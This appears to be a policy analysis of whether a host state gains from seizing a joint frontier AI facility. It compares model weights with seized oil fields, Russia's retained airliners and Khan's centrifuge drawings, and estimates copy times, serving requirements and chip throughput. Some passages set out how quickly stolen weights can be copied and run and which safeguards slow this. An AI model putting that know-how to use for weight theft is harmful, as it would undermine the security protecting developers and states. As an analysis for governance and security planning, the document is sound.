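# Copyable model weights and what a host state gains by seizing a joint AI facility

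## What a joint AI facility contains and what seizing it means

A joint AI facility is a data centre where several states, or companies from several states, train or run frontier AI models (the most capable of their day) together. Policy researchers have proposed such facilities mainly because the computing power for a leading model may soon cost more than most states can afford alone, and because a shared project would make it harder for one government to control the result. No international organisation ran a frontier AI project when the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed the options in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*.

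The host of a joint AI facility is the state where it is located. The host controls the land, the power lines and the police outside the gate, whether or not it leads the project, so it could seize the facility. Governments have seized foreign-owned oil fields many times. Some fear that an AI facility would tempt its host more than an oil field does, because a trained model can be used immediately, while an oil field brings in money slowly and needs foreign engineers.

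### Model weights, training and inference

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called the model weights, and developers set them through training. As *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes, developers run enormous quantities of text, images or audio through the network, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. Once training ends, the weights are a very long list of numbers in computer files, which anyone with access can copy without loss.

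Training accounts for most of the expense. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, a developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing power but a lot of human labour. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

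Inference is the use of the finished model. Someone asks a question, and the chips combine it with the weights to work out an answer. Each use costs very little compared with training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens of inference (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The weights take up only terabytes, so they fit on a few hard drives. The report concludes that, to use the model, someone who obtains the weights needs only chips for inference and the architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights themselves may reveal.

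Chips for inference have become a bigger hurdle since then. Reasoning systems, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer, need more computing power each time someone uses them. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends linked groups of 64 or more AI chips for serving its Kimi K3, a model whose weights are public, and *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes from this that possession of weights is "necessary but not sufficient". The need for chips is a serious problem for a thief who has only copied the weights, but less of one for a host that captures a whole data centre, because the chips are in the same building.

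### What else is in the building

Chips, and the power supply and cooling that keep them running, account for much of the cost. Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a frontier cluster typically costs about ten times as much as one training run on it. Extrapolating from past growth, he suggested that by 2030 a single run might need the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce.

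The facility also holds the model's weights, its training data, and the code that trains the model and serves it to users, all of which fit on disks. Users interact with the model through a system that includes filters against misuse, links to other software, and tools that let the model plan and act. These are separate programs, so someone who copied only the weights would have to rebuild them.

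The staff's know-how is the hardest part of the facility to seize. In a companion report on the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, RAND found that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes it much harder to protect than weights. It can easily leak a little at a time, but a host state would struggle to capture all of it in a sudden seizure.

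### Proposals for joint development

The philosopher William MacAskill set out the most concrete recent plan, "Intelsat for AGI", in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the international body that states founded to own a global satellite communications network. Forethought's earlier *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) preferred Intelsat to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN as a precedent, since AGI would probably serve commercial purposes more than military or scientific ones.

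MacAskill's founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their role in the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. A further 10% would go to countries in good standing, roughly those that don't train their own frontier models, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

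Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so several members would be hosts, though very unequal ones. MacAskill warns that the United States might take full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI. To guard against this, he proposes kill switches and divided weights, which "Open seizure, secret copying and denying the model to partners" discusses. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that he has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly.

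Belfield's plan gives the United States more power and more of the hardware. His "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" would join the United States with Britain, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. He sees the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35, as the closest precedent. The United States leads that programme, and its allies share the cost and receive access in tiers. He doubts that members of the partnership would vote, and thinks the US government would more likely decide after notifying or consulting the others, who could always leave. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by its national security agencies. He thinks spreading them over several countries would be less efficient, more expensive and less secure.

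He leaves open where the finished model would run. The project could keep the weights and give users in member countries access over a network, or it could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, much as a central enrichment plant ships uranium fuel to power stations under inspection. The choice matters more for the host question than he acknowledges. An ally that only has network access has no weights on its soil to seize and no fallback if Washington cuts it off. If the project sends out licensed copies, every member state that receives one becomes a small host, with weights it could seize.

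An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), suggested putting the facility in a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, rather than in the strongest member. This single, extremely secure facility would have the sole right to train advanced AI, and members would ban large training runs everywhere else. The paper does not address political feasibility, and its proposed limit on computing power is out of date. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 had already used about twenty times that amount.

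MAGIC is still useful as the extreme case. If the ban held, whoever seized the site would have the world's only frontier model, and a small state would be best placed to seize it. But Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that researchers could work remotely and would not need to move to the site. A host could therefore end up with the chips but few of the people who know how to continue the work.

Instead of a joint state project, Bostrom favours having one or more companies with shareholders from all over the world develop AGI. The host government would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign owners to sell. He counts expropriation among the main risks and would spread data centres over several countries to make it harder. Other governments could then, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their own soil if the United States broke its promise.

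### Seizure, secret copying and denial

Suppose four states, Arden, Belmar, Corvia and Dunmark, build one facility in Arden. Arden, the host state, provides the land, the electricity and the guards. Belmar provides the chips, Corvia most of the money, and Dunmark most of the researchers. They have just finished training a model. Its weights are stored on site, and people in all four countries use the model over a network.

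Seizure means that Arden openly takes control of the facility against its partners' will. Soldiers enter, officials take over the control room, and the foreign staff go home. Arden now has the chips, the weights, the code and any employees who choose to stay. The partners know by evening, and Arden can expect no more chips from Belmar and no successor model from Dunmark's researchers. Its model is now frozen, meaning that its makers no longer update or replace it. Heavy taxes or restrictions on what the project could sell would not count as seizure, because the partners would still control the facility.

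If an Arden technician instead secretly copies the weights onto a drive, the project continues. Arden keeps its share of the benefits and gets the next model when the others do, and its technician may copy that one too. But to run the copy, Arden needs its own chips or a way to use the project's chips without anyone noticing.

Denial means stopping the partners from using the model or the chips. Arden can do this by cutting the network cable, even if it gains nothing itself. For example, it could flood the building and leave all four states with nothing.

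Seizure does not always deny the model to its former operator, either. If Corvia keeps a backup of the weights at home, Arden's soldiers capture the model without depriving Corvia of it. Corvia loses the use of the chips in Arden but can keep running the model if it has enough chips elsewhere. Oil is different, since the former operator cannot sell a barrel that the host has already sold. To gain a lead over its partners (the number of months a rival needs to match a given model), Arden has to take the model and also keep them from running it. If they keep a working copy, Arden has only caught up with them.

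### The argument in five premises

The claim that Arden's facility would tempt it more than an oil field of similar cost comes down to the following steps.

1. The trained capability is complete in the weights. Whatever the partners spent on chips, data and research ends up in files, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes as the end product of the entire investment. The test of this premise, including how much the code and the staff add, comes in "What a host would control the day after taking an AI facility".

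2. The host can run the model without the partners. RAND's short list of requirements supports this, and a host that takes the building takes chips as well. It still has to keep them working without the foreign companies that made and managed them. The same section tests this premise, and "The Gulf AI campuses as a test of the argument" looks at it on real sites.

3. The gain comes at once. In other words seizure brings a one-shot payoff, available in full on the day and not earned over years of operation. "What host states gained from earlier seizures: oil fields, aircraft and centrifuge designs" checks this against cases in which a state captured a machine or a set of drawings and then had to make use of them.

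4. So the temptation exceeds that of an oil host. The "so" carries a lot of weight here. A gain that arrives quickly can still be small, and Arden has to compare it with everything it would receive by staying in the project. Nor were oil hosts stuck with slow returns and foreign engineers for ever: their bargaining power grew once the investor had sunk its money and local people had learned to run the field, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. "When seizure pays better than staying in the project" works through the comparison, and "Open seizure, secret copying and denying the model to partners" considers whether a tempted host would bother with soldiers at all.

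5. The gain lasts long enough to matter. *AI Security Priorities* contains the warning that adversaries who steal weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage. That is a statement about catching up. Staying level afterwards is harder for a host with a frozen model, because its former partners can go on training new ones elsewhere. How many months the advantage would survive is the subject of "How fast a seized lead would shrink".

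## What host states gained from earlier seizures: oil fields, aircraft and centrifuge designs

Most states that took over foreign oil companies waited years to do it, and some waited decades. The economist Raymond Vernon explained the wait in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) with the obsolescing bargain, which *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments. People who worry about joint AI facilities expect host states to seize them without such a wait. Whether that is plausible depends on why the oil states waited and on how much states could do with foreign technology they had seized.

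### The obsolescing bargain

Before drilling starts, the company has the stronger bargaining position. Nobody knows whether there is oil, the host lacks the money and skill to find out, and the company can take its capital to another country. So the host offers low taxes and a long concession. If the company strikes oil, its position starts to weaken. The risk that justified the generous terms has gone, and the company cannot move its wells, pipelines or refinery, which gives the host leverage. Meanwhile local people take jobs in the field and learn to run it. The host then reopens the contract and asks for higher taxes, more local managers or a share of the equity. Finally, it takes over when it thinks it can manage without the company.

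During Algeria's learning stage, Algerians replaced most of the foreign staff in its oil industry. At independence in 1962, the industry employed 9 Algerian managers and engineers and 562 foreign ones. By 1971 it employed 970 Algerians and 381 foreigners in those jobs. Over the same period, the number of Algerian technicians and supervisors rose from 370 to 9,382, while the number of foreign ones fell from 2,590 to 431. In February 1971, Algeria took majority control of the French oil companies on its soil.

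*Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs* describes Venezuela's takeover of its oil industry as a 17-year process. The government stopped leasing new fields in 1958, and from then on the companies expected to lose the rest, but the state received the last of the assets only in 1975. In the years before the handover, the companies cut their foreign staff and explored less while they pumped more. The state got a working industry, but the companies had already stopped investing in its future. Partners who expected the host of an AI facility to seize it could do something similar, for example by keeping their newest model elsewhere.

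Vernon built his model on mines and oil fields, and it fits factories less well. Stephen Kobrin tested it in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), using data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that relative bargaining power explained the terms companies and hosts agreed on, but that in manufacturing, power did not shift steadily towards the host as it did in oil and mining.

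The usual explanation is that technology in many manufacturing industries keeps changing. An oil well works much the same way twenty years after the drillers leave, so what local engineers learn stays useful. A pharmaceutical or electronics plant depends on its parent company for new products and processes. By the time the host's engineers have mastered one generation, the parent is making the next, and a host that seizes the plant loses access to it.

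Frontier AI changes faster than any industry in Kobrin's sample, so on this reasoning a host has more to lose by seizing an AI facility than by seizing an oil field. But this assumes the host wants to keep the facility competitive for years. If a single generation of a model is valuable enough, a host might accept being cut off from the next one. The obsolescing bargain is a theory about hosts that learn gradually, so it explains little about an asset they can benefit from with almost no learning.

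### When governments took oil companies

In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), the economists Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin ask why governments have repeatedly taken over foreign oil companies. This is puzzling because a government that runs an oil field less efficiently than a foreign company should prefer to leave the company in place and tax it, raising the tax when the oil price rises.

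Their explanation is that nobody can force a government to keep its own promises about tax. The company's only protection is the government's interest in future tax revenue. In their model the two sides meet again in every period. When the government decides whether to nationalise, this period's oil is ready for sale, so it can take all of it. In return it pays a one-off cost *C*, which covers lawsuits, sanctions and the like, and no private company will work with it again. It also has to spend γ times as much as the company would for the same amount of investment, with γ greater than 1. An efficient arrangement in which the government never nationalises exists only if

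$$\frac{p_{\max}}{P} \;\le\; \frac{C}{PK^{\alpha}} + \frac{\delta(1-\alpha)}{1-\delta}\left(1-\gamma^{-\alpha/(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The left side is the highest possible oil price divided by the average price *P*. *K* is the company's investment, α (between 0 and 1) is how strongly output responds to investment, and *PK*<sup>α</sup> is the average value of one period's oil. The discount factor δ is how much the government values the next period relative to this one.

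Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and nationalising costs nothing (*C* = 0). If the government has to spend 1.5 times as much as the company, the right-hand side is 1.5, and the deal survives as long as the price never rises more than 50% above its average. If the government has learned enough to need only 1.1 times as much, the right-hand side falls to about 0.4. Since the highest price cannot be below the average, no such deal can last unless *C* is large. This is Vernon's obsolescing bargain, in which only the penalties for nationalising protect the investor as the host learns.

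*Цены на нефть и риск национализации* ("Oil prices and the risk of nationalisation", 2008), a Russian version of the study, tests the main predictions on historical data from 149 countries between 1955 and 2003. It counts 98 expropriations in 40 of them, most in the 1970s. *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, the same team's English summary on VoxEU, counts 73 for the shorter period 1960 to 2002. The definition is broad and includes formal nationalisation by law, takeovers outside the law (workers occupying a plant, for example), sales under government pressure and forced changes of contract that transferred ownership.

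For each country and year, Guriev and colleagues recorded whether at least one oil expropriation took place. They then estimated how the probability varied with several things:

- the oil price, measured as its deviation from what the previous year's price and the long-run trend would predict
- the limits on the executive's power (on a scale from 1 to 7) and the level of democracy (0 to 10)
- the literacy rate, as a rough measure of skills
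- a change of leader, oil production, income per person, population and region.

The oil price had the clearest effect. Its coefficient stayed between 1.79 and 1.82 in all six versions of the pooled regression, so a price twice as high as expected multiplied the odds of an expropriation by about 3.5. A new leader also raised the risk. Expropriations occurred in only 91 of 5,064 country-years, or under 2%.

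Governments were also more likely to expropriate when institutions were weak, but this result is less robust. Limits on executive power averaged 2.5 out of 7 in country-years with an expropriation and 4.0 in the others. The effect shrank by more than half and lost statistical significance after controlling for literacy, but returned when income was added in a smaller sample. Comparing each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as legal tradition or religion, still showed that governments expropriated more often when institutions were weaker.

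Better-educated countries expropriated less often, which is evidence against Vernon's view that hosts nationalise once they have learned to run the industry. Average literacy was 42% in country-years with an expropriation and 65% in the rest. Guriev and colleagues had allowed for either outcome, because an educated civil service is better at running an oil company but also better at taxing one. Literacy is also a poor measure of whether a country has petroleum engineers, and it tends to rise with the quality of economic institutions. The finding therefore weakens the idea that skill is the main trigger but does not refute it.

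Researchers disagree about why nationalisations came in waves. Mahdavi (2014) thinks each one makes it easier for other governments to follow. Guriev and colleagues think the common oil price is enough to explain the waves, since it gives every host the same incentive at once.

The closest equivalent of an oil price shock for an AI facility is probably the day a much more capable model finishes training. What is in the building suddenly becomes more valuable, while the penalties for taking it stay the same. "When seizure pays better than staying in the project" formally compares the two.

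Investors have also gained some protection since the 1970s. Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that governments can no longer easily renegotiate contracts, because investment treaties protect companies that refuse. The treaties raise *C* in the model, but they don't remove the temptation. In 2007 Venezuela's government raised the state oil company's share in the Orinoco projects from 40% to 78%, and ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips gave up investments worth billions of dollars.

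### Abadan, 1951 to 1954

People usually cite Iran to show that a seized oil industry needs foreign engineers. In 1950 the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government held 51%, was producing about 700,000 barrels a day there, more than a third of all Middle Eastern output, according to Time. Its refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. Iran nationalised the industry in spring 1951. Output fell by about 96%, from 242 million barrels in 1950 to 10.6 million in 1952, according to Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

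Iran had few engineers of its own. The original concession of 1901 required the company to employ Iranians but exempted technical staff. Jefroudi (2017), in *If I deserve it, it should be paid to me*, a history of the industry's workers, notes that this exemption covered everyone from the manager to the foremen. For decades Iranian governments asked for more Iranians in senior posts, but at nationalisation at most 30 of the company's 300 top officials were Iranian, and most of those were administrators. Time's *Foreign News* predicted in June 1951 that Iranians could at best keep the existing wells going and run the refinery in a patchy way. In Vernon's terms, Iran had skipped the learning stage and gone straight to the last one.

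But the order of events suggests that the boycott did more damage than the loss of engineers. The company withdrew its tankers in June 1951. The oil could not be shipped, so the storage tanks filled up and the refinery had shut down by the end of July. The last British employees did not leave until October, so exports had stopped while many of the engineers were still there.

The boycott then made it hard for Iran to replace the technicians who had left. The United States, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, Pakistan and West Germany refused to let their technicians work for Iran, and only Italy agreed. In July 1952 the Royal Navy forced the *Rose Mary*, an Italian tanker carrying Iranian oil, into the British port of Aden. Iran had no large tanker fleet and no sales network abroad.

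Companies replaced the missing Iranian oil by pumping more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq, and Middle Eastern output grew by about 10% a year from 1951 to 1953. Anglo-Iranian also refined more at its other plants, according to a company newspaper advertisement reprinted in *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran* (Norouzi, 2025). The boycott therefore cost the buyers little but badly hurt Iran, where oil had paid for most government spending.

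It is hard to say how much oil Iran could have produced with willing buyers but no foreign engineers, because it never had the chance to try. Its output of 10.6 million barrels in 1952 mainly reflects how little it could sell. The later recovery does not help to separate the effect of losing engineers from that of losing buyers, because the international consortium of oil companies that took over from Anglo-Iranian after the 1953 coup brought back both at the same time.

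The boycott worked because the oil was worth little to Iran unless foreigners bought it. But a host can use a seized AI model at home, for its own research, administration or armed forces, without needing tankers or foreign customers. Only a host that planned to sell the model's services abroad would face anything like the Abadan boycott.

### The nationalisations of the 1970s

Twenty years later, host states took over far more oil, and most of them kept producing it. Iraq nationalised the Iraq Petroleum Company in 1972 and had more than doubled its output by 1979. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, kept many of the company's foreign staff, and produced more oil in 1980 than in 1973.

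These hosts had advantages over Iran in 1951. They had more trained people, as in Algeria, and they could still pay foreign companies for technical help without letting them own the fields. Nearly every important oil-producing developing country nationalised in the same decade, so buyers could not easily go elsewhere. Oil was also scarce, and the former owners still wanted to buy it.

Bolivia's vice president, Álvaro García Linera, described the same arrangement in 2007. He said foreign companies could bring their capital, machinery and know-how to Bolivia and earn profits there, but would never again own the gas and oil.

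Hosts still lost efficiency. In a sample of countries that expropriated foreign oil companies, output per worker fell by 30% to 60% relative to the United States. Venezuela did especially badly, with production and productivity falling sharply as nationalisation began and continuing to decline afterwards even though the industry expanded. The evidence therefore suggests that a host that loses its foreign engineers can usually keep existing wells running, but runs them less well and finds less new oil. This is a weaker claim than the one people draw from Abadan.

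Keeping a trained model running at an AI facility is closer to keeping a well flowing, while building the next model is the equivalent of developing new oil and takes the kind of skill Venezuela had lost before the handover.

### The aircraft Russia kept in 2022

Russia kept several hundred foreign-owned airliners in 2022. Unlike an oil field, which pays out over decades, an airliner is a finished machine. When Russia invaded Ukraine that February, its airlines were flying around 500 aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. European Union sanctions gave the owners until 28 March to end the leases. On 14 March President Putin signed a law that let the airlines put the planes on the Russian register and keep flying them. The owners recovered only a few dozen, and AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, lost more than 100.

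Russia had joined the Cape Town Convention, a treaty meant to help owners recover aircraft from defaulting airlines, but this made little difference once the government decided to keep the planes. In June 2025 the High Court in London ordered insurers to pay several leasing companies more than $4 billion for the aircraft they had lost, which left insurers bearing much of the cost.

Russian airlines could use the seized planes immediately because their own pilots already flew them and their own mechanics did the routine maintenance. The airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and roughly 112 million in 2024, on a fleet that still depended heavily on Boeing and Airbus aircraft. The main limit at first was where the planes could fly, because one that landed in a country willing to enforce the owner's claim might never come back. Most therefore flew within Russia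 or to friendly states.

Keeping the planes in the air was harder. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support in March 2022, and Bermuda and Ireland, where owners had registered most of the planes, suspended the planes' airworthiness certificates. Russian airlines stripped parts from some planes to repair others and bought more parts through intermediaries. A Reuters analysis of customs records, published in August 2023, found that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023 through countries such as Tajikistan, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China and Kyrgyzstan.

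The newest planes had problems first. By late 2024 about half of Russia's Airbus A320neo family jets were out of service, mainly because their engines needed specialised overhauls that Russian workshops could not provide. Sanctions were only part of the reason, since a manufacturing defect had also grounded jets with the same Pratt & Whitney engines in other countries. Older, simpler models were easier to keep flying.

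A seized machine can be useful on the first day and still depend on its maker for years. Three years later, Russia was still flying most of the planes it had seized, at a higher cost and with fewer spares. The makers' refusal to help reduced the fleet's value slowly, and smugglers slowed the decline further.

The chips in an AI data centre resemble the airliners Russia seized more closely than the model does. Chips are complex machines from a few foreign makers, and they fail, so a host that seized them would need replacements. Having hundreds of Boeings and Airbuses did not enable Russia to build equivalents quickly. Its own replacement airliners, which it had planned before the war, ran years late.

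### Khan's centrifuge drawings

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took information rather than a source of income or a machine. In 1972 he began working in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. These are fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier and far more common uranium-238. In 1974 his employers asked him to help translate German documents about Urenco's newer centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with design information and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

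This was secret copying, not seizure, but it shows how far a state can get with a stolen design.

Pakistan set up a dedicated centrifuge programme in 1976, first enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978, and reached weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s, roughly six years after the programme began. It bought the parts and equipment it could not make, and its list of suppliers may have been worth as much as the centrifuge drawings. A Dutch company sold it thousands of steel tubes for the rotors, a Swiss company supplied equipment for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges, and the British subsidiary of an American firm supplied electrical inverters to control their speed.

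Pakistan was fast compared with other states that used these designs. Khan's network sold centrifuge drawings to Iran in 1987, but Iran first produced low-enriched uranium in a working cascade (a linked group of centrifuges) only in 2006. This was partly because Iran suspended the work at times under international pressure. Libya bought designs and large numbers of parts from the network in the late 1990s and gave up its programme in 2003 without having enriched a significant amount of uranium. The three countries started from much the same information but differed in how many skilled engineers they had, how well they could buy or make precision parts, and how determined they were.

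A drawing is therefore the clearest example of something a state can copy easily but may still need years to turn into a product. Model weights are already a finished product, so they largely avoid this problem. The training code and design knowledge, from which a host could try to build a new model, are closer to Khan's drawings.

The theft did not give Pakistan a lead over Urenco's owners. Urenco went on to develop much better centrifuges while Pakistan was still working with designs from the early 1970s. This hardly mattered for a bomb, because uranium from an old centrifuge is as good as uranium from a new one. A frozen model could likewise keep its value if the host needs it for a task the model can already do, such as finding weaknesses in a neighbour's outdated software.

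### Comparing the assets

The table compares the three kinds of asset with model weights. The last row is provisional because it assumes the host has enough working chips and the software to serve the model to users.

| Asset | Usable on day one? | Needs outside help? | Loses value with time? | Can the host copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field and refinery | Partly. Existing wells can keep flowing, but income depends on tankers and buyers | Yes, though less once local staff have learned; hosts in the 1970s could hire it | Slowly, as wells run down and exploration drops | No |
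| Leased aircraft | Yes, where the host's airlines already fly them | Yes, for parts and engine overhauls | Over several years, newest types first | Not in practice |
| Centrifuge drawings | No. Pakistan needed about two years for a first sample and about six for weapons-grade uranium | Yes, for precision parts and materials | Slowly for making a bomb, faster for commercial competition | Yes, at almost no cost |
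| Model weights (provisional) | Yes, with enough chips and serving software | Little to run the model at first, more to repair the chips or train a successor | Probably quickly where the host needs a lead, more slowly for tasks the model already does well | Yes, perfectly and at almost no cost |

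## What a host would control the day after taking an AI facility

The day after Arden's soldiers seize the joint facility, the chips are still running and the foreign staff are preparing to leave. Whether Arden has a working model depends on which parts of the facility it can use without Belmar, Corvia and Dunmark. The table assumes that these partners had no time to delete or lock anything.

| Part of the facility | When Arden can use it | What could delay or prevent this |
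|---|---|---|
| Weights | At once | Encryption, if the key is abroad |
| Software that serves the model | At once if it is on site, otherwise after days or weeks | Unusual design features that public software does not support |
| Chips, power and cooling | At once, with gradual losses over the following years | Lack of spare parts; chips that accept only approved code |
| Training code and data | After weeks for adapting the model, after many months for training a successor | Too few engineers who know the code |
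| Unpublished research methods | Partly, after months or years | Knowledge that left with the researchers |
| Staff | Local staff at once, foreign researchers not at all | Local staff who know only their own part of the work |

### The weights

A model's parameters are the numbers in its weights, so the size of the files is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at one byte each and 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10 billion bits per second, so copying the 2-terabyte version takes about 27 minutes.

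Arden can use the model without copying it, because it already has the disks. But once a second copy is in a military data centre, the partners can no longer undo the seizure by retaking the building. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) consider how the US government could respond if a foreign state stole a powerful model. They note that nobody can "unrelease" the weights afterwards, and conclude that governments should focus mostly on prevention.

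Developers can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If the only outgoing link carried 1 megabit per second, sending out 2 terabytes would take about 185 days. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, recommend a physical limit on outgoing data, so that the weights stay inside even if other protections fail. Such a limit works against a thief who has to send the files over a network, but it does little against a host that holds the building and its disks.

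Some measures against theft could make a seizure worse for the partners. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops, but expects them to keep weights only in data centres in future. If the only data centre holding the weights is in Arden, a seizure would leave the partners without the model. A backup in Corvia would let them keep a copy, but it would also give thieves another place to attack.

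### The software that runs the model

Serving software loads the weights onto the chips, divides the calculation among them and handles requests from many users at once. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and claims that adversaries can easily deploy stolen weights. Others think it could be much harder, because weights are useless without software that matches the model's architecture.

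One participant in an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, guessed that someone with only a secret model's weights might need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years to run it, depending on how many new features the developers had invented. He mentioned Gemma, Google's family of open models, which took outsiders considerable effort to get working properly even though they had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code.

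The upper end of that range is a guess, and other participants were more optimistic. The weight files usually show the sizes of the model's layers and often their names. Someone who can take the weights can probably take some of the code too, and then the architecture is not very hard to work out. This is even more true of Arden, which has captured servers that were running the model the night before. The objection is stronger for a technician who leaves with only the weights on a drive.

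Open-weight models offer evidence of how quickly a company can start running a model it didn't develop. Their developers publish the weights, and other companies run them on their own chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft was offering it on its Azure cloud by 29 January.

Outsiders can also run these models well. According to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis continuously tests models on hundreds of chips with popular open-source serving software. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises the company's hardware with SemiAnalysis results for two Chinese models, GLM5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which neither NVIDIA nor SemiAnalysis trained. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that TileRT, a serving program by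 outside programmers, ran the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5 on a single server at up to 500 tokens per second for one user. That is about three times as fast as standard software ran it on a newer 72-chip rack. Converge Digest names Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI among the companies that run other developers' models as a business on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

First attempts to run a model outside its developer's own service often have faults. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, users complained about uneven quality, and a Meta executive said that outside versions would need several days to settle. Later that year, Moonshot tested companies that served its Kimi K2 model and found that some made many more errors than its own service when the model had to call other programs. So a model can appear to work while performing worse than it should, and a host without the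 developers' tests might not notice for some time.

The job may be harder for Arden than it was in these cases. Developers of open models publish code and documentation with the weights, and they often help the makers of serving software before the release. Nobody would help Arden, and its engineers may be less experienced than Microsoft's. But Arden would have a complete working system, with its settings and logs, which someone who downloads an open model does not get.

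A leak is closer to a seizure in that the developer did not plan it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023. About a week later, a volunteer programmer had its smallest version running on a laptop. But Meta had already published code for running the model, and LLaMA was tiny by the standards of 2026.

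If Arden captures the serving software, it can probably keep the model running from the first day. If it has to use public tools instead, getting a model of conventional design running would probably take days or weeks, and one with many unpublished features could take much longer.

### The chips and how many copies they could run

One loaded set of weights can serve many users at once, so a "copy" here means one stream of work, such as an AI agent writing a program, not a separate set of files. The number of copies depends on how many tokens per second the site can generate and how fast each copy has to work.

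Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers 10 Times More AI Token Throughput Than Blackwell* gives DeepSeek R1's throughput as 80,000 tokens per second on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip rack from the Blackwell generation, and 800,000 on its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72. These figures are most likely per megawatt, although the article gives them for a 150-megawatt deployment. They are far too low as totals for a whole site, because the older system would then produce only about 530 tokens per second per megawatt, roughly what TileRT got from one server for one user. CoreWeave, a cloud company, found the same tenfold difference on the same model and measured it in tokens per second per megawatt.

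On that reading, a 100-megawatt site full of Blackwell racks would generate about 8 million tokens per second. Vera Rubin's advantage is less certain. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) measured 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt, comparing early Vera Rubin samples with the GB200 as it performed in July 2026. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims a gain of up to 30 times over a later Blackwell rack, the GB300, on a larger model, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

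The table assumes that each copy runs at 160 tokens per second, a speed at which Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* compares the two generations. That is about 120 words per second at RAND's rate of about three words per four tokens.

| Chips in the 100-megawatt site | Tokens per second | Copies at 160 tokens per second | Copies if Arden reaches a tenth of that |
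|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | 8 million | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Vera Rubin at 5.4 times Blackwell | 43 million | 270,000 | 27,000 |
| Vera Rubin at 10 times Blackwell | 80 million | 500,000 | 50,000 |

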